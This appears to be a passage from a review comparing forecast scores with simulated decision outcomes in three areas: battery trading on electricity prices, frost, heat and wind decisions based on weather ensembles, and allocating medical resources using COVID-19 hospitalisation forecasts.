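The simplest of Hirsch and Ziel's models, climatology, draws past prices at random. The naive model repeats the prices from a week earlier and adds randomly chosen past errors. Two versions of LEAR, a standard regression model, predict each hour's price from recent prices and other data. One simulates errors by resampling past ones, and the other by drawing from a normal distribution. The last three models are versions of DLENAR, which also predicts how uncertain each price is. These three have identical marginals and were used in the earlier comparison of dependence.

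The battery holds 10 megawatt-hours, loses 5% of the energy in charging and another 5% in discharging, and takes one, two or four hours to charge. An optimisation program chooses the trades with the highest expected profit, or with the highest CVaR for the worst half, quarter or tenth of cases.

The DLENAR models earn the most for an owner who wants the highest expected profit, and they also have the best CRPS. They are better at finding the hours that matter to this owner, when the day's prices are lowest and highest. Their errors in timing these two hours add up to 5.3 hours on average, compared with 6.3 for LEAR and 11.1 for climatology.

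Climatology's CRPS is five times DLENAR's, and score and profit easily agree when models differ that much in quality. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compared a larger set of 192 price forecasts and found that two standard measures, root mean squared error and mean absolute error, were only weakly correlated with revenue. Measures of how well a forecast matched the shape of the daily price curve were more strongly related to revenue.

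Risk aversion changes the ranking. When the owner maximises CVaR for the worst quarter or tenth of cases, they earn the most with LEAR with resampled errors and the second most with LEAR with normal errors. DLENAR with a single set of correlations ranks first only when CVaR covers the worst half of cases. The next table shows how often profits fell below the predicted value at risk (VaR) for a one-hour battery with one cycle a day.

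| Model | CRPS | Worst half (target 50%) | Worst quarter (target 25%) | Worst tenth (target 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 56.3 | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Naive | 29.2 | 68% | 57% | 43% |
| LEAR, resampled errors | 13.5 | 55% | 43% | 32% |
| LEAR, normal errors | 13.2 | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| DLENAR, no dependence | 10.8 | 59% | 39% | 24% |
| DLENAR, one set of correlations | 10.8 | 59% | 37% | 19% |
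| DLENAR, a set for each weekday | 10.8 | 59% | 37% | 19% |

(The 23% for LEAR with normal errors comes from the same battery with two cycles a day.)

Hirsch and Ziel publish these rates as differences from the target. Negative differences mean too many breaches according to their caption, but too few according to their text. The text must be right, because LEAR with resampled errors has a difference of +22 points for the worst tenth, which by the caption's definition would be an impossible breach rate of −12%. The text also gives that model's excess as 11 to 23 points for the two most cautious objectives, but the values in the table run from 17 to 23.

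With the most profitable model for a very cautious owner, profits therefore fell below the model's risk limit on about a third of days instead of a tenth. A forecast that understates risk can both raise average profit and make such breaches more frequent. Suppose a trade's profit is normally distributed with a mean of €20 and a standard deviation of €20. CVaR for the worst tenth is then about −€15, so the cautious owner should not trade. If the forecast gives a standard deviation of €10 instead, the calculated CVaR is about €2 and the owner trades. The average profit rises from zero to €20, but profits fall below the predicted VaR 26% of the time.

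The program chooses the best action under each forecast as measured by CVaR, not total profit. Ranking the models by total profit can therefore favor those that understate risk, as in the earlier example of a cautious owner. An owner who wants the extra profit could relax the risk limit and use a better forecast.

Even the best DLENAR models breach their limits far too often for chance to explain. If the true breach rate were 10%, the observed rate over 1,831 independent days would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. In the column for the worst half, VaR is the forecast's median profit, which does not depend on the spread of a symmetric forecast, yet DLENAR's profits fall below it on 59% of days. One reason for the breaches is probably that DLENAR's forecasts for the chosen trades are too optimistic on average, as we would expect when an owner picks the most attractive of many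 uncertain trades.

Climatology's low rates may partly reflect days without a trade. Its 7% would match the target if the owner made no trade on 30% of days. If LEAR also had days without a trade, its breach rate on actual trades is even higher than the table shows.

DLENAR also does best in cross-scoring, in which every model predicts the profit from the same trades. Its three versions predict the results of all the models' trades best, including the trades that LEAR chose. Climatology also does surprisingly well, especially for the most cautious owners. This doesn't show in its CRPS, but its Dawid–Sebastiani score of 176.8 is better than the two LEAR models' scores of 180.6 and 182.4.

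Hirsch and Ziel find similar results whether they score VaR alone or VaR and CVaR together, and take this as a sign that the choice of score does not matter. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. If they measured profits in euros, their joint score barely changes with the predicted CVaR once it is well above zero, so the two scores would agree almost automatically.

They apply Diebold–Mariano tests to the cross-scores but report none for the profits, so the evidence that LEAR understates risk is much stronger than the evidence that it earns more.

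The ranking changes with the owner's attitude to risk, and the permitted trades also matter. Many battery studies allow only one purchase and one sale a day. For a one-hour battery and an owner who ignores risk, this restriction does not reduce earnings. A cautious owner earns more when allowed up to 24 trades, because spreading the energy over several hours reduces risk. The gain is largest for climatology and for DLENAR without dependence. The restriction therefore exaggerates the benefit of modelling dependence and makes simple forecasts look worse than they are.

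### Weather: one degree of frost or another

Raeth and Ludwig compare IFS ENS, the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on historical weather data. ArchesWeatherGen produces its forecasts in 24-hour steps. Both sets of forecasts cover Europe on a coarse grid, up to 15 days ahead.

In the frost problem described earlier, let $u$ be the share of unprotected plants that would die, which falls from 1 at the critical temperature to 0 three degrees above it. A number $r$ between 0 and 1 sets how serious a missed frost is compared with needless protection:

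$$\text{loss without protection}=10\,r\,u,\qquad \text{loss with protection}=10\,(1-r)(1-u).$$

Comparing the two expected losses shows that the farmer should protect the plants when the expected value of $u$ exceeds $1-r$, so the decision uses only one number from the forecast. Suppose the critical temperature is 0°C and $r$ is 0.6. One forecast gives 1.5°C for certain, and another gives −5°C or 8°C with equal probability. The expected share of dead plants is 0.5 under both, which is above the threshold of 0.4. Both forecasts therefore lead the farmer to protect the plants and predict a loss of 2, even though only the second includes a chance of hard frost.

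The heat problem has the same form, with critical temperatures between 30°C and 38°C. In the wind problem, a producer promises a tenth of capacity, two tenths and so on, or shuts the turbines off. Promising more earns more, but the producer has to buy expensive power to cover any shortfall. The producer's choice resembles the newsvendor's choice of how many copies to order.

The table compares the machine-learning model with IFS ENS. The cost gap is the difference between predicted and observed cost.

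| Decision | Days ahead | Cost gap | Observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, low critical temperatures | 15 | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high critical temperatures | 15 | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high critical temperatures | 10 | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind, highest shortfall penalty | 1 | Smaller | Slightly lower |

The two models have almost the same CRPS for night temperatures 15 days ahead. But a grower of hardy plants would have paid less with the machine-learning model, while many growers of delicate plants would have paid less with IFS ENS. In the CRPS, a model's advantages at some temperature thresholds can offset its disadvantages at others. Raeth and Ludwig vary both the critical temperature and $r$, which produces something close to a two-dimensional Murphy diagram and shows that neither model is better for everyone.

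They doubt that a general warm or cold bias explains the frost results. Their calibration histograms show no systematic bias 10 to 15 days ahead, and the differences remain when both kinds of mistake cost the same. But these histograms pool all forecasts, so a model could still produce a flat histogram if it was too warm on cold nights, when farmers most need accurate forecasts, and too cold on mild ones.

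For heat, the machine-learning model does better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. With a critical temperature of 36°C, the two models tie exactly in many central European places because it is never hot enough there for either model's forecast to justify protection. Including those places in an average makes the models look more alike than they are for users who face a real choice.

For wind power, forecasts one day ahead matter most because producers sell most of their output a day ahead. At that range, the machine-learning model has a slightly worse CRPS but slightly lower observed costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that a small overestimate of wind speed by IFS ENS may contribute to this difference. Below a turbine's maximum output, power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a 5% overestimate of wind speed leads to an overestimate of about 16% in power.

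At longer range, the wind cost gap can shrink because uncertain forecasts often lead the producer to shut the turbines off, which has the same small cost whatever the wind does. The predicted cost is then correct even if the forecast is poor. At some lead times, the model with the smaller cost gap also has the higher observed cost.

Each action is the best one under its forecast, so the observed cost is a proper score for either model. The comparison between the models is less reliable, because Raeth and Ludwig use different records of the actual weather for each. They score IFS ENS against the European Centre's own analysis and the machine-learning model against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. If the two records differ by half a degree on a night when frost damage is partial, then with $r=0.6$ the loss from leaving plants unprotected changes by 1, out of a maximum of 6, even if the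 forecasts are identical. Some of the difference in cost may therefore come from the records.

The published cost gaps are weaker evidence than the observed costs. Raeth and Ludwig average the absolute gap on each occasion, which can reward a false forecast, as the flood example showed. They also report no significance tests. One year of data on a European grid contains many forecasts but far fewer independent cases, because a single cold spell affects many places for several days. The changes in ranking look systematic, since they follow the critical temperature, but repeating the comparison for other years with one shared weather record would be a better test.

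### Epidemics: where to send 15,000 units

Gerding and colleagues imagine an official who must divide $K$ units of a resource, such as ventilators, among states before knowing how many patients will need them. Let $x_i$ be the number sent to state $i$ and $y_i$ the number needed there. The official wants to minimise the total unmet need. Moving a unit to a state that is more likely to run short reduces expected unmet need, so in the best allocation every state has the same forecast probability of having enough. Each $x_i$ is therefore the same quantile of its state's forecast, with the quantile level chosen so that the allocations add up to $K$.

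The *allocation score* is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided:

$$S=\sum_i\max(y_i-x_i,\,0)-\max\Big(\sum_i y_i-K,\,0\Big).$$

The second term is the shortage that remains no matter how the official divides the supply. It does not depend on the forecast, so subtracting it keeps the score proper.

In one of the paper's examples, the forecasts of need in two states are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. Under these forecasts, the best allocation splits any supply 1 to 4. Suppose the actual needs are 1 and 10. The table extends the example to two larger budgets.

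| Units available | Sent to each state | Unmet need | Unavoidable | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.2 and 8.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast scores worst when the supply equals the total need. When the supply is much smaller, almost every unit is used, and when it is much larger, even a poor split covers everyone. A second forecast with means of 2 and 8 would get the same scores in every row because it leads to the same split, although it predicts twice as many patients. Dependence between states also doesn't affect the score, because unmet need is added up state by state.

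Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many research teams. They assumed each hospital admission created a need for one unit and set the supply at 15,000 units. For comparison, they used the *weighted interval score*, a weighted sum of quantile scores that approximates the CRPS. As a benchmark, they divided the supply in proportion to each state's population.

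The next table gives selected results for forecasts of 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, when 19,581 people entered hospital. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | Allocation score, 15,000 units | Weighted interval score | Allocation score averaged over budgets from 200 to 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 326 |
| Division by population | 865 | None | 366 |
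| Hub's combined forecast | 873 | 159 | 438 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,097 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 418 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 1,214 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 1,102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of the ten models that week but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the actual admissions in many states, but they would have led the official to send too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select generally predicted too few admissions, which worsened its weighted interval score, but it came closer to the right proportions between states, which determined the allocation.

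The rankings agree more over a longer period. In that week, the two scores put 30 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order and 14 in opposite orders, with one tie. For the nine models with forecasts in all 13 weeks from late November to late February, they put 30 of 36 pairs in the same order. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns still has the best weighted interval score of the nine, 67 against 70 for the Hub's combined forecast, but its average allocation score of 526 is fourth among the models. The combined forecast has the best allocation score, 389, and is the only one to beat division by population, which scores 464.

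The size of the budget affects both the scores and the rankings. Gerding and colleagues describe the ranks as fairly stable, and constant over a wide range of budgets around the actual need. When they give most weight to budgets near 15,000, the top three and bottom three models stay the same. But giving equal weight to all budgets from 200 to 60,000 moves USC-SI_kJalpha from third to seventh among the ten models, and JHUAPL-Gecko from fourth to second.

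The results for large budgets may partly reflect how the researchers filled in the tails of the forecasts. Teams submitted only 23 quantiles for each state, from the 1% to the 99% level. When the budget is well above the predicted need, the allocation can depend on quantiles above the 99% level, so Gerding and colleagues used normal distributions for the tails. A team that expected a small chance of an enormous outbreak in one state might have allocated the supply quite differently than those tails imply.

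For this reason the score, as Gerding and colleagues applied it, does not strictly measure the teams' best actions. They acknowledge that computing it afterwards from submitted quantiles makes it improper, because an honest team could have received a better expected score by submitting other quantiles. They expect the distortion to be small when the allocation falls between the submitted levels. A forecasting hub could avoid the problem by announcing the rule in advance and asking each team for its allocation at several budgets.

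The paper does not report a test of the differences in allocation score. The combined forecast's lead over division by population averages 75 units a week, or 0.5% of the supply. With 13 independent weeks, that lead would be significant only if the weekly differences had a standard deviation below about 124 units. Scores were highest in the few weeks when admissions were close to 15,000, so those weeks strongly influence the averages. In the week shown above, division by population did slightly better. One winter is too little to establish that the combined forecast would beat division by population again.

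### How far simulated decisions stand in for real ones

In all three studies, the simulated user relies only on the forecast and takes it at face value. Real users adjust for known faults. A trader who noticed that LEAR's risk limits failed on a third of days would widen the model's forecasts before the next trade, and health officials combine forecasts with recent admissions and expert judgement. These evaluations measure a forecast's value to someone who follows it mechanically. An experienced user, who already has other information, may gain more or less from it.

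Simulation also lets the researchers replay the same five years of prices with all seven models, whereas a company that trades with one forecast sees only the profit from those trades. This works because none of the simulated actions changes the outcome. Hirsch and Ziel keep their battery small for this reason, and Gerding and colleagues exclude vaccines, which would reduce the number of patients whose needs the forecast predicts.

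The battery example is the closest to a real decision, because its payoffs follow from actual market prices and a program can carry out the trades. But many battery owners also trade in other markets, and the German day-ahead market has since moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices. Raeth and Ludwig use real temperatures with invented costs, and they point to crop economics and insurance as fields with established ways of estimating such costs. The medical example is the most hypothetical, because it specifies no particular resource and has no record of how officials divided one. It also treats an unmet need as equally serious everywhere and leaves out fairness between states.

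Gerding and colleagues suggest running pilot studies with officials and comparing a forecast's allocations with those that experts choose without it. This comparison would show whether the forecast improves on current practice, which ranking models against each other cannot show.

Small changes to the simulated decision altered the rankings, so its details matter. A fruit grower could use the frost results only after finding out what temperature kills the blossom and how much protection costs. A battery owner would need to know how much risk the company really accepts, and a health official would need to know how large the supply will be.
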